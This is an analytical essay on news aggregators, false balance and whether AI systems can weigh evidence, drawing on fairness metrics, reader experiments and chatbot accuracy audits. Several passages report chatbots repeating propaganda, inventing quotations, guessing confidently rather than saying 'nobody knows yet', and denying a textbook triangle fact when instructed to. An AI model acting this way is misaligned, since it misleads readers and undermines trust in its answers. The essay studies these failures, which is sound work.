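- **Equal Fairness** depends on the gap between the most and least represented political sides. A summary with 60 percent left-leaning sentences, 30 percent centrist and 10 percent right-leaning has a gap of 50 points, and equal thirds have a gap of zero, the best score.
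- **Ratio Fairness** compares the political mix of the summary with the mix of the articles. If half the articles lean left, about half the summary should too.
- **Entity Coverage** is the share of people, organisations and places in the articles that the summary also mentions.
- **Entity Sentiment Similarity** measures whether the summary is as positive or negative about the main people and organisations as the articles were.

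None of these measures includes the strength of the evidence for a claim. The team separately checked whether summaries were factually consistent with the articles, but a summary that repeats an article's false statement passes that check. Equal Fairness directly rewards equal space. Ratio Fairness doesn't inflate a side that few articles represent, but it reproduces the proportions in published coverage, which may have little to do with the evidence. Huang and colleagues note that the two measures conflict, because a summary that follows lopsided coverage can't also give every side an equal share.

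The models often nearly left out one side, even when the team gave them equal numbers of left, centre and right articles. Each side should have made up about 33 percent of the summary, but the centre's share ranged from 4 to 22 percent. Gemma's largest model produced 25 percent left, 9 percent centre and 66 percent right, while a small Qwen model produced 48 percent left, 4 percent centre and 48 percent right.

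Some of the shortfall may come from the measurement. The researchers labelled articles as centrist based on their publisher, but a classifier labelled the summaries by their wording, and the two methods can disagree about the same sentence. If the models do omit centrist content, they could create false balance. When left-leaning and centrist outlets report one finding and right-leaning outlets report another, omitting the centrist outlets makes a two-to-one split look even. If only the omitted side reports a dissenting finding, readers may think an open question is settled.

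Telling the models to be fair produced mixed results. The team tried four kinds of fairness prompt, and the most dependable gave step-by-step guidance on representing each viewpoint in proportion. But the fairness prompts lowered Entity Coverage in all three families, so the summaries mentioned fewer of the people and organisations in the articles. A summary that replaces "the state laboratory" with "officials", for example, could deprive readers of the best clue to why one claim deserves more trust. Having the largest model in each family pick the fairest summary didn't work reliably either.

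Larger models weren't consistently fairer, and medium-sized ones usually did best within their family. Newer models may well do better on all five measures, but a model with a perfect Equal Fairness score would still give weak and strong claims equal space whenever they came from different political sides.

### Ten articles about lead in the water

An invented example shows where aggregators lose the evidence. Ten laboratories test a town's tap water for lead, and ten outlets each report a different laboratory's result. Nine results are above the legal limit and one is below it. Assume the tests are independent and equally good, so the support really is 9 to 1. Four outlets lean left, four are centrist and two lean right. One of the right-leaning outlets reports the low result.

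| Step | What the software does | High results to low results |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gathers all ten articles | 9 to 1 |
| Group by topic | Files them under "town water" | 9 to 1, but with no record of who found what |
| Label by slant | Marks four left, four centre, two right | 9 to 1, still with no record |
| Select | Takes the most-read article from each side | 2 to 1 |
| Fill the slots | Writes one "unsafe" summary and one "safe" summary | 1 to 1 |
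| Merge | Gives both summaries equal space | 1 to 1 |

The final text might read, "Some tests found high levels of lead, while others found the water safe," even though nine of the ten tests found high levels.

Most of the distortion occurs when the software selects articles and drops seven of the nine high results. The 2-to-1 split also depends on which of the two right-leaning articles got more clicks, which is not evidence about the lead. If the other one had been more popular, the software would have selected three high results and no low one, and readers would not have learned that a laboratory disagreed.

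A service that skips selection and counts outlets can also give the two results equal weight. If eight sister sites republish the article with the low result, the story has 18 articles, nine reporting each result, although nobody has tested the water again. This is an execution error in a system meant to count independent reports, and detecting the copies would restore the 9-to-1 count.

The fairness measures don't detect the problem, even if they correctly identify which outlet each sentence came from. Under Equal Fairness, a nine-sentence summary should have three sentences from right-leaning outlets. All three could describe the low result, which would then take up a third of the summary despite coming from one-tenth of the tests. Under Ratio Fairness, a ten-sentence summary should have two sentences from right-leaning outlets. If both described the low result, it would take up a fifth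 of the summary, still twice its share of the tests.

A company can avoid false balance and still show the low result. "Nine of ten tests found too much lead; one found less" includes every result, and a reader who doubts the nine can look up the tenth. The fault lies in treating the aim of showing contrary findings as a demand for equal numbers or equal space, not in the aim itself. Even a perfect model would produce false balance if it followed that demand.

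The example is easier than real news because each article reports one equally good test, so counting articles is the same as counting evidence. If nine outlets had reported the same contaminated sample and the tenth had reported the only careful test, the accurate count of nine to one would mislead readers more than presenting the two sides as equal.

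## Do readers take side-by-side display as a sign of equal evidence?

The sentence "Some tests found high levels of lead, while others found the water safe" misleads only readers who conclude that the tests were roughly split. Other readers might ask how many tests there were. Several experiments offer evidence on which reaction is more common, but most used newspaper-style articles, short comments or a mock TV debate, so applying their results to an aggregator's page takes some guesswork.

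The experiments also measured different outcomes. Accuracy is how well readers' beliefs about a claim, or about how many experts accept it, match the facts. Polarisation is how far apart political groups' opinions are, or how much the groups dislike each other. Trust is readers' confidence in a source. A page can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, two parties' supporters would become less polarised if they all came to believe the same falsehood.

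### Two comments and the true numbers

*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) told every participant how many experts actually held each position, so participants could have judged the consensus from those numbers alone.

Three of his experiments were about films. Americans recruited online estimated the overall scores, from 0 to 100, of ten films from the review site Metacritic, without seeing the titles. Critics had agreed that five of the films were good and were more divided about the other five. For each film, a control group saw only a table of how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. A "balance" group saw the table and also read a line from the most positive review and a line from the most negative one, both labelled as such.

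In all three experiments, the balance group distinguished the good films from the mediocre ones less sharply. The effect sizes were d = 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The largest effect came from the experiment in which people had to rate each excerpt before estimating the score, which ensured that they read the excerpts.

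These effects look smaller on the original scale. In the first experiment, the balance group put the good films 34.3 points above the mediocre ones, compared with 35.4 points for the control group. In the third, the gaps were 30.5 and 35.1 points. The balance group's estimates were significantly less accurate only in the first experiment. Koehler excluded participants who barely separated the two kinds of film, so these averages leave out any readers whom the excerpts thoroughly confused.

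The third experiment also asked how much the critics had agreed in general, and the balance group's average was about one standard deviation below the control group's. Part of that difference may come from how people understood the question, since those who had just read ten pairs of clashing excerpts might say that "the reviews" often disagreed and mean only the ones they read.

Koehler's last experiment more closely resembled news. Each of 393 participants saw one economic statement and a table showing what percentage of a panel of economists agreed with it. The economists were nearly united on two of the four statements. For example, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38 percent agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably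 harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 percent disagreed. The balance group also read one comment from an economist on each side.

The comments made the economists seem less united, mainly on the statements where they did agree. People who read the comments were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The effects were small, accounting for about 2 to 3 percent of the variation in answers that other factors left unexplained. When Koehler asked how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement, the comments had no significant effect on the answers. Readers may therefore have remembered the numbers fairly well and still felt that the experts were divided.

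Koehler told his participants how he had chosen the comments, and the comments influenced them anyway. This partly answers the defence of full-spectrum framing that readers have no reason to infer anything from a template they know always includes one article per side. Koehler also cites an older experiment in which people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and still judged other guards by him, although they knew he was unusually cruel.

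### Articles about vaccines and climate change

Koehler measured what people thought experts believed. Other researchers have asked what readers themselves believe after a falsely balanced article.

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. Three covered a claimed link between vaccines and autism, with one giving claims for and against the link, one only claims against it, and one only claims for it. The fourth was on an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. The belief that experts were divided statistically explained at least some of the lower certainty. That fits the critics' account, but it's weaker evidence than the main result because Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned which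 article people read, not what they believed about experts.

The same pair ran a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates for *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013). Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and less likely to say they would have their future children vaccinated. Few undergraduates are about to make that decision, so their answers are only a rough guide to what parents would do.

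*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) found a similar pattern for climate change in three experiments. People who read a contrarian view thought that fewer experts accepted the consensus, even if they also read the consensus view. Whether the contrarian was an expert made no difference. Rapp's explanation (*False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Northwestern University, 2022) is that people tend to believe whatever they can easily recall, so a false claim can influence them later simply because they have heard it before.

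The contrarian view also lowered perceived consensus when it appeared alone. So the experiments show that adding the accurate view didn't fully cancel the effect of the false one, but they don't show that pairing them caused the harm. A balanced page could still leave someone better informed than the false article by itself. Critics and defenders could both be right, because critics tend to compare a balanced page with an accurate article, while defenders compare it with whatever partisan outlet the reader would otherwise have opened.

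Koehler notes that some earlier results were mixed. Corbett and Durfee found in 2004 that readers thought the science less certain when an article mentioned studies with opposite results, but comments from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect. In 2012, Jensen and Hurley gave people pairs of news articles that either agreed or disagreed about a scientific controversy. This is probably the newspaper experiment closest to what an aggregator does. The disagreeing pair made readers less certain about the science on one issue and more certain on another.

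### How well corrections work

A weight-of-evidence statement tells readers how much evidence or expert agreement supports each side. In the climate experiments, perceived consensus and personal belief did not fall, and sometimes rose, among participants who read such a statement after the contrarian argument. This seems inconsistent with Koehler's results, because his participants had exact numbers and the comments still affected them.

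The two findings can both be true, because the researchers made different comparisons. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 97 percent of experts accept a claim, and readers who have been told nothing guess 70 percent. After a falsely balanced article, they guess 60. Readers who see the article and then a weight-of-evidence statement guess 80, and readers who see only the statement guess 90. The statement more than offsets the article's effect, because 80 is higher than 70, which is the comparison Imundo and Rapp were interested in. But the article still distorts readers' judgement, because 80 is lower than the 90 they would have guessed from the statement alone, and Koehler was asking about that difference.

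Other researchers have found partial remedies. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) reports that describing how expert support is divided between conflicting claims can reduce some of the uncertainty those claims create. Format also seems to matter. According to Koehler, Dixon and colleagues found in 2015 that numbers did more to protect readers' beliefs about vaccines and autism when shown with a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority.

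A consensus statement can increase support for vaccines even if no contrary claim appears next to it, according to *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, a randomised experiment. The paper cites a survey in which more than half of American adults were unsure whether certain vaccines cause autism. This means many readers have no firm belief to protect them from a falsely balanced article. But telling people about a consensus generally changes their estimate of expert agreement more reliably than it changes their own views.

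### A panel of five against one

If readers take the space a claim gets as a sign of how much evidence supports it, giving the better-supported side more space should help them. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch tested something close to this in three experiments with 887 people, nearly all students at German universities (*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, 2020).

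Participants read about a made-up disease and a recommended vaccine for it, then watched a mock TV discussion in which someone attacked the vaccine's safety and the honesty of health authorities. The panel had either three supporters and three opponents of the vaccine, or five supporters and one opponent. A supporter either answered the attack or stayed silent. In the second and third experiments, some participants first read a short explanation of false balance. Before and after the discussion, everyone rated their attitude to the vaccine and their intention to get it, and the later experiments also measured confidence in its safety and in the authorities.

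The table shows how much each measure affected the change in people's ratings. The figures are partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after allowing for the other factors.

| Rating | Five against one | Warning about false balance | Answering the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude, experiment 2 | 0.1% (not significant) | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Intention, experiment 2 | under 0.1% (not significant) | 3.7% | 7.8% |
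| Confidence, experiment 2 | 0.4% (not significant) | 2.7% | 10.8% |
| Attitude, experiment 3 | 0.5% (not significant) | 0.3% (not significant) | 11.6% |
| Intention, experiment 3 | 0.6% (not significant) | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| Confidence, experiment 3 | 0.2% (not significant) | 2.2% | 15.4% |

Having supporters outnumber the opponent on the panel had almost no effect. The first experiment gave some sign that it might help if a supporter also answered the attack, but the later experiments didn't confirm this. In the second experiment, about 80 percent of participants could recall exactly how many supporters had been on the panel, so most had noticed the imbalance. In the third, all the panellists spoke, and the result was the same.

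This fits poorly with the critics' first premise, that readers take space and position as signs of how well supported a claim is. But the experiments measured people's own attitudes, and participants might have noticed that the vaccine had more support without changing their attitudes. Ignoring the number of supporters would also have been fairly reasonable, because Schmid and colleagues divided the same arguments among more speakers, so five supporters offered no more evidence than three. Nine independent laboratory tests are different because each one adds evidence.

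Answering the attack worked best, but when an aggregator shows three articles from one day, they often don't answer each other. The warning had a smaller effect but would be easy for an aggregator to show. If an aggregator put it above every story, though, it might also make readers dismiss a dissenter in a dispute that really is open. The experiments couldn't detect this, because in every discussion the dissenters were attacking a well-supported position.

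### Experiments on Ground News and similar displays

*Beyond partisan filters* (Bram, 2024) is the study closest to a real aggregator. It used the Blindspot Report, a weekly Ground News email about stories that one political side has mostly ignored, which then had about 115,000 subscribers. In July 2021, Bram randomly assigned subscribers to receive different versions of the newsletter. 1,234 people completed both a survey the day before it went out and another that began the day after.

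Bram chose four stories. Left-leaning outlets had paid little attention to the Biden administration's decision to turn back Cuban refugees at sea, or to its view that COVID-19 was as likely to have come from a laboratory as from animals. Right-leaning outlets had paid little attention to a Republican governor's warning that vaccine misinformation was killing people, or to leaked papers about a Kremlin plot to help Donald Trump. For each story, Bram asked readers how important the issue was, what their position was, whether they approved of how the parties handled it, and how polarised politicians were on it.

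Four stories and four questions gave 16 chances to find an effect by luck, so Bram lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.003125 (0.05 ÷ 16). None of the 16 average effects met it. When he looked at political groups separately, only the refugee story stood out. Democrats who received it saw less difference between the parties on the issue, and Republicans became more favourable to welcoming the refugees. Among the 642 people known to have opened the email, the Democrats' change remained clear, but the Republicans' was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level.

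CJR reported the Republicans' change as an example of what the service can do. It is a poor example of the benefits of reading the other side's news, because right-leaning outlets had covered the refugee story, so it wasn't a blind spot for Republicans. Democrats were the ones seeing a story their side had neglected, and what changed was their view of the parties. Bram's suggestion that surprise mattered is plausible, since Biden had promised to admit more refugees, but one story out of four is weak evidence for it.

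Bram's subscribers had signed up to see news they might otherwise miss, so they were probably easier to influence than most people. On average, they said the newsletter helped them notice their own biases and understand views they disagreed with. These answers show that subscribers liked the newsletter, but his other measures changed very little.

For false balance, the biggest gap is that none of Bram's questions tested whether readers could tell a well-supported claim from a poorly supported one. He also studied an email about a neglected story rather than a page that shows three versions of a story side by side.

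Two other experiments used displays more like that page. *Enabling News Consumers to View and Understand Biased News Coverage* (2021) tested about 120 online workers, some of whom saw an overview with excerpts from across the political spectrum before they read individual articles. The overview did not significantly change how aware they were of bias in those articles, but with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. *HearHere* (2024) tested an AI-based system that shows news from both sides. Over three days, 52 percent of the articles that participants read opposed their preferred political stance, although some had said they rarely read such articles. The result suggests that a two-sided display can get people to read the other side, at least during a study, but it doesn't show what they learned.

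As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives readers AI-written summaries of the left, centre and right and then tests their beliefs about the evidence. The newspaper experiments could understate the effect of such a page. Participants in Koehler's film study concluded that critics disagreed a lot in general after seeing only ten balanced items, and an aggregator's users may see ten in a morning. The experiments could also overstate the effect, because users can click through to full articles and the political labels may lead them to discount one side altogether.

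### Showing people opposing views

*Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021) summarises several randomised experiments on whether seeing opposing views makes people less hostile to the other side. The results were mixed. In one experiment, Levy encouraged people to subscribe to the Facebook pages of liberal and conservative outlets. Participants were willing to engage with news from the other side, and their dislike of that side fell. In another, opposing views from celebrities had no effect on participants' willingness to change their opinions, and opposing views from experts drove opinions further apart.

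Levy's result is the more encouraging one for aggregators, since it involved ordinary news outlets on a service people already used. But liking the other party more doesn't make someone better at judging its claims. A conservative who learns from liberal outlets that liberals are decent people might become less polarised, but also less accurate if they believe a false statistic they read there.

False balance may also increase polarisation. There is some evidence that falsely balanced climate coverage lowers perceived scientific consensus more among supporters of free markets than among others. If so, a page that gives both sides equal space in order to bring readers together could move their beliefs about the science further apart.

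### Slant labels and AI authors

Benton thinks that slant labels make opinion pieces less persuasive because they raise "the cost of changing your mind". A label could do this by making readers feel, before they reach the argument, that agreeing with it means siding with their political opponents. People often judge a policy partly by which party supports it, so Benton's explanation is a reasonable guess, but it isn't evidence about how aggregators' labels affect beliefs about facts.

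Even if labels make people harder to persuade, their effect on accuracy would depend on which side is right. Labels may lead conservative readers to dismiss a left-leaning outlet's correction of a false figure, but they may also lead liberal readers to correctly reject the false figure just because a right-leaning outlet published it. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could show readers the same articles with and without labels, vary which side is correct, and ask what the true figure is.

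Stanford researchers reported in 2025 that people were more receptive to a message opposing their views when they believed it came from an AI. Someone who would ignore a rival partisan might therefore read an AI-written summary of the same argument with an open mind. That openness would be useful if the argument were sound, but it would make readers easier to mislead if a template had required the AI to produce an objection where no good one existed.

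Being receptive to an AI's argument is also different from trusting a news service that uses AI. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* found that learning a newsroom had used AI affected people more than being told why or whether a person had checked the result. It cites the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 32 percent of Americans said they trusted AI.

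Lower trust in a summary can make readers' beliefs more or less accurate. If nine tests found high lead levels and one found a low level, but the summary says only "some" and "others", a suspicious reader may open the articles and find the numbers. If the summary reported all ten results correctly, a suspicious reader might turn to a worse source.

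## Can a machine tell which claims are better supported?

An aggregator can tell readers that nine of ten tests found too much lead only if somebody has worked that out. A service with thousands of stories a day would need software for most of this. AI systems are often good at judging a claim when reliable sources have already examined it. They do worse when the evidence is new, scarce or copied from a single source, but their answers tend to sound just as confident.

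### From a claim to a judgement

In 2026, a false claim circulated that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. When researchers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition against him, it answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts, not audited data, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Other chatbots did worse. NewsGuard found that DeepSeek repeated the claim and cited Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, part of a network of fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

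To tell which claims are better supported, a system has to extract the claims, find evidence, judge how reliable and independent the sources are, combine what they report, and state how certain its conclusion is.

A small change in wording can make extraction fail. "Eight million people signed" and "a website displayed eight million signatures" need different evidence, and the second could be true while the first is false. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, records many such errors. In one, Gemini reported that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned selling and supplying them. A system that extracted the wrong version from an accurate article and then checked it would mark the article as false.

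A search for evidence can miss the best source or find an outdated one. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. A system may also cite a page that doesn't support its answer. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI overviews had no support in the cited sources.

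Reports from even reliable sources are weaker evidence if they aren't independent. Suppose an outlet is four times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, its report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. Two such independent reports multiply the odds by 16, but if the second outlet copied the first, the correct figure is still four. A system that mistook one report and nine copies for ten independent reports would multiply the odds by more than a million. Software can easily make this mistake if it credits a wire story to whichever site reprinted it. A toolkit the EBU published for developers lists wrong attribution of syndicated content among the errors assistants make.

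The last step is to express uncertainty or abstain, but chatbots now rarely abstain. They refused 17 of the 3,113 questions in the EBU study. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, while the share of questions on which they repeated a false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent. Fewer refusals explain only part of that rise, because the share also rose among the questions the chatbots answered, from about 26 percent (18 out of 69) to 35 percent.

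OpenAI researchers have suggested that models behave this way because training and testing reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model scores higher by always guessing. Some tests of conflicting evidence also reward guessing. A prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026) gives a model documents that may contradict each other and requires it to answer A or B. That is reasonable when researchers already know the right answer, but an aggregator also needs a model that can report when the documents don't settle the matter.

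### What persuades a language model

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) tested which features of a web page make models more likely to accept its answer. The models received questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer, along with real web pages that supported opposite answers. A page's relevance to the question mattered much more than its style. Scientific references and a confident tone had little effect or made a page slightly less convincing. This protects models from pages that merely look authoritative, but a weak page could still convince them over a well-sourced one by matching the question more closely.

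Newer models can discuss where a claim came from, as ChatGPT did with the petition, but they don't do so reliably. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers from Anthropic's Claude when it failed to debunk a falsehood than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled the model, or there may have been fewer good sources on those questions.

Models respond to evidence in a broadly sensible way. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), every model tested became more confident in a correct answer when given evidence for it. Conflicting evidence left the models with low confidence, which the researchers took as a sign that the models weren't simply following it. Whether low confidence is appropriate depends on how good the conflicting evidence is. An anonymous post that contradicts a large trial, for example, should hardly change anyone's confidence.

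A model may also see only part of the evidence. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested five models on 30 contested historical, political and religious questions. Each question came either alone or with three to seven one-sentence arguments, all for the same side. Each model answered 50 times, and the study used the majority answer.

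When the arguments came in a single paragraph before a direct yes-or-no question, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the favoured side on 18 of the 30 questions, up from 4. Llama 3.3 70B went from 3 to 13, and the much smaller Mistral 7B from 0 to 3. The format mattered a lot. When the arguments came as a dialogue in which gpt-oss-120b had supposedly said yes to each one, it agreed on only 5. When Cisneros-Velarde asked models to confirm a view with a yes or no, nearly all the answers stayed neutral. Replacing the arguments with ones from other questions reduced agreement, so the models were responding at least partly to the content of the arguments.

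Changing an answer after hearing new arguments isn't necessarily a mistake. Cisneros-Velarde had screened out false arguments, and many of the questions were about values. But a careful judge who hears seven arguments for one side will wonder what the other side would say. The results suggest that a model that reads only one side's articles could reach a different conclusion from one that reads the whole group. An aggregator therefore has good reason to collect coverage from every side before weighing it, however much space it later gives each claim.

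People can also push a model towards an answer without offering any evidence. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and ran each prompt ten times. Every prompt stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. Half of the prompts also told the model to focus on evidence that either supported or challenged the belief.

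The researchers paired every prompt with its opposite, so a model that ignored the user's wishes would match them 50 percent of the time. Without explicit instructions, the models stayed close to that rate. Only Qwen 2.5 72B (56.5 percent) and GPT-5 Nano (54.3 percent) agreed with the user's belief significantly more often than chance. Explicit instructions had a much larger effect. The share of answers that followed them ranged from 59 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference.

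The models also followed instructions on factual topics. They did so 75 percent of the time when the topic was whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Following the instruction meant giving the textbook answer in half of the triangle prompts, so the models must have denied the textbook fact in at least half of the rest. Some justified this by citing triangles on curved surfaces.

The design probably exaggerates the danger for ordinary users, who rarely ask for a one-word answer and one-sided evidence together. It more closely resembles prompts written by companies, such as AutoJourn's template, which explicitly tells a model to produce reasons for disagreeing. An aggregator that wants a model to assess a claim should therefore not tell it which side to support in the same prompt.

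### How often chatbots get the news wrong

In the EBU and BBC study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, using 14 languages. Of the 2,709 answers they assessed, 45 percent had at least one significant problem. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had significant accuracy problems. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, which raised the overall rate above the 30 to 37 percent found for each of the other three.

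The journalists had a stake in the result because they worked for publishers whose articles the assistants use, and they had to judge which problems were significant. But many of the errors are clear. Perplexity, for example, made up a quotation from Birmingham City Council about a strike by refuse workers. The assistants had also improved in the BBC's own tests, where the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent about six months later. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but it doesn't appear to have published another round by early December 2026.

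Other organisations have tested newer models. NewsGuard regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news, and published its January results in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). It also helped NPR test six chatbots on 15 falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran, with one neutral and one leading question about each. In *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI covered a wider range of topics, from foreign affairs to consumer questions, and used AI judges to grade the answers.

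| Test | Date | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | May–June 2025 | 30 common news questions, four assistants | 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | False claims in the news, ten chatbots | 35% of answers repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | Ten false claims, 11 chatbots | More than 28% repeated the claim |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | 3,136 prompts, four chatbots | About 30% had at least one factual error |
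| NPR | July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 false claims, six chatbots | About 25% failed to debunk the claim cleanly |

These figures don't form a trend because the tests measured different things. NewsGuard and NPR chose questions about falsehoods that were spreading, which are harder than most questions people ask. Google objected to NPR's test partly for that reason. Forum AI counted an answer as wrong if it contained a single error, so long answers had more chances to fail. If each of an answer's 20 claims has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, about a third of such answers will contain an error, even though 98 percent of the claims are true.

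Forum AI found error rates of 9 percent for ChatGPT, 25 percent for Gemini, 41 percent for Claude and 43 percent for Grok. On elections, nearly 36 percent of all answers contained errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's judges agreed with its human experts 86 percent of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much, but the gap between 9 and 41 percent is large. Claude had the best average score for source quality despite its high error rate, so good sources evidently don't ensure that a model reports them correctly. In one answer, Claude attributed two quotations to Raúl Grijalva, a congressman who had died, when the source had named Adelita Grijalva.

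Error rates are also more useful when compared with those of an alternative. NPR found that chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people learned about as much from a chatbot as from searching. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse in NPR's test than both chatbots and ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, but Bing's failed on most. An aggregator's short summaries may resemble these summaries more than a chatbot's long answers, so the chatbot figures could understate how often an aggregator would err.

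### Checked claims and breaking news

Judging a claim is easiest for a system when someone has already checked it. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, this measure combines how often the model was right when it used the label with the share it found of the claims PolitiFact had given that label, then averages the six results.

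Standard models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models did slightly better on average. Web search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score, but Google's models rarely cited sources when they had web search and scored lower than they did without it. When DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best model reached 0.90.

The last result is less impressive than it looks because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six supplied about 98 percent of the time, so a model mainly had to recognise it and copy the label. DeVerna and colleagues concluded that models are limited by their access to information rather than by their reasoning, but this test can't establish that. GPT-4o's search version had a similar shortcut, as it linked to the relevant PolitiFact article in 46 percent of its answers.

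Copying a good verdict is still useful, because an aggregator could match claims in its articles to existing fact-checks and show readers the result. The low scores that models got when answering from memory also understate their ability, since even careful people may disagree about whether a claim is "Half true" or "Mostly true". All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable.

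A model can copy fact-checking only after someone has done it, and on a breaking story nobody has. In the EBU study, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47 percent of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake.

Thin evidence doesn't fully explain that gap. The journalists asked about the March 2025 earthquake roughly two months after it struck, when better figures were available. But early reports stay online, and an assistant that mixes articles from different days can present an old count as the current one. An aggregator could avoid much of this problem by using the publication dates it already has. It can't do much about the first hours of a story, when the only evidence may be one police statement and a few posts. The accurate answer at that stage is that nobody knows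 yet, but chatbots seldom say so.

Propaganda can fill the gap in the meantime. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Publishing a correction helps, but not always. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after it wrote about the false claims.

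Slow-moving facts cause fewer problems, but they do change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed their answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic topics. But some presented outdated policies as current, or gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A company that tested its system only once could easily miss these errors, since an answer that is right on the day of the test may be wrong a month later.

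### Outlet ratings as a shortcut

Rating outlets takes much less work than checking claims, and the raters agree fairly well. In a 2022 paper on health misinformation, Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Media Bias/Fact Check's scores and NewsGuard's, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Lin, Lasser and colleagues compared six sets of ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023) and found that they generally correlated highly.

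Such agreement makes it unlikely that the ratings are arbitrary. But the raters may agree partly because they draw on the same fact-checks. A high correlation can also come mainly from easy cases. Raters who can all tell the Associated Press from a hoax site will have similar scores overall, even if they disagree about two ordinary newspapers.

The ratings are a reasonable starting point when outlets contradict each other. Suppose outlet A is right about 98 percent of its claims and outlet B about 80 percent, and their errors are independent. The chance that A is right and B wrong is 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.196, and the chance of the reverse is 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016. If exactly one of them is right, a reader should therefore trust A, but A will be wrong in about one of every 13 such disputes (0.016 ÷ 0.212).

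In practice A's advantage is probably smaller. An outlet earns its 98 percent mostly on routine facts such as names, dates and court results, while disputed claims tend to be new and hard to confirm. A reliable newspaper can also trust a mistaken official. The New York Times's high rating would have made its false story about the fire extinguisher seem better supported.

A rating also can't show whether a system has used a reliable outlet's work properly. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical Radio France segment as evidence. The BBC's 2006 article on bird flu may well have been accurate when it came out.

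The political objection to scoring also applies to using ratings to choose evidence. DeVerna and colleagues found that the GPT search models mostly cited sources with high NewsGuard scores, and that those sources leaned left. As with Apple News's choice of outlets, either bias or a real difference in reliability could explain the lean.

### One model behind many services

People often check a doubtful claim by looking at another service. This works much less well if both services use the same model.

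Suppose five aggregators each assess a claim, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is under 1 percent, and the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If all five send the same articles to the same model with similar prompts, they will all be wrong together close to 10 percent of the time. When that happens, a reader who compares them will find five matching answers and reasonably become more confident in the mistake.

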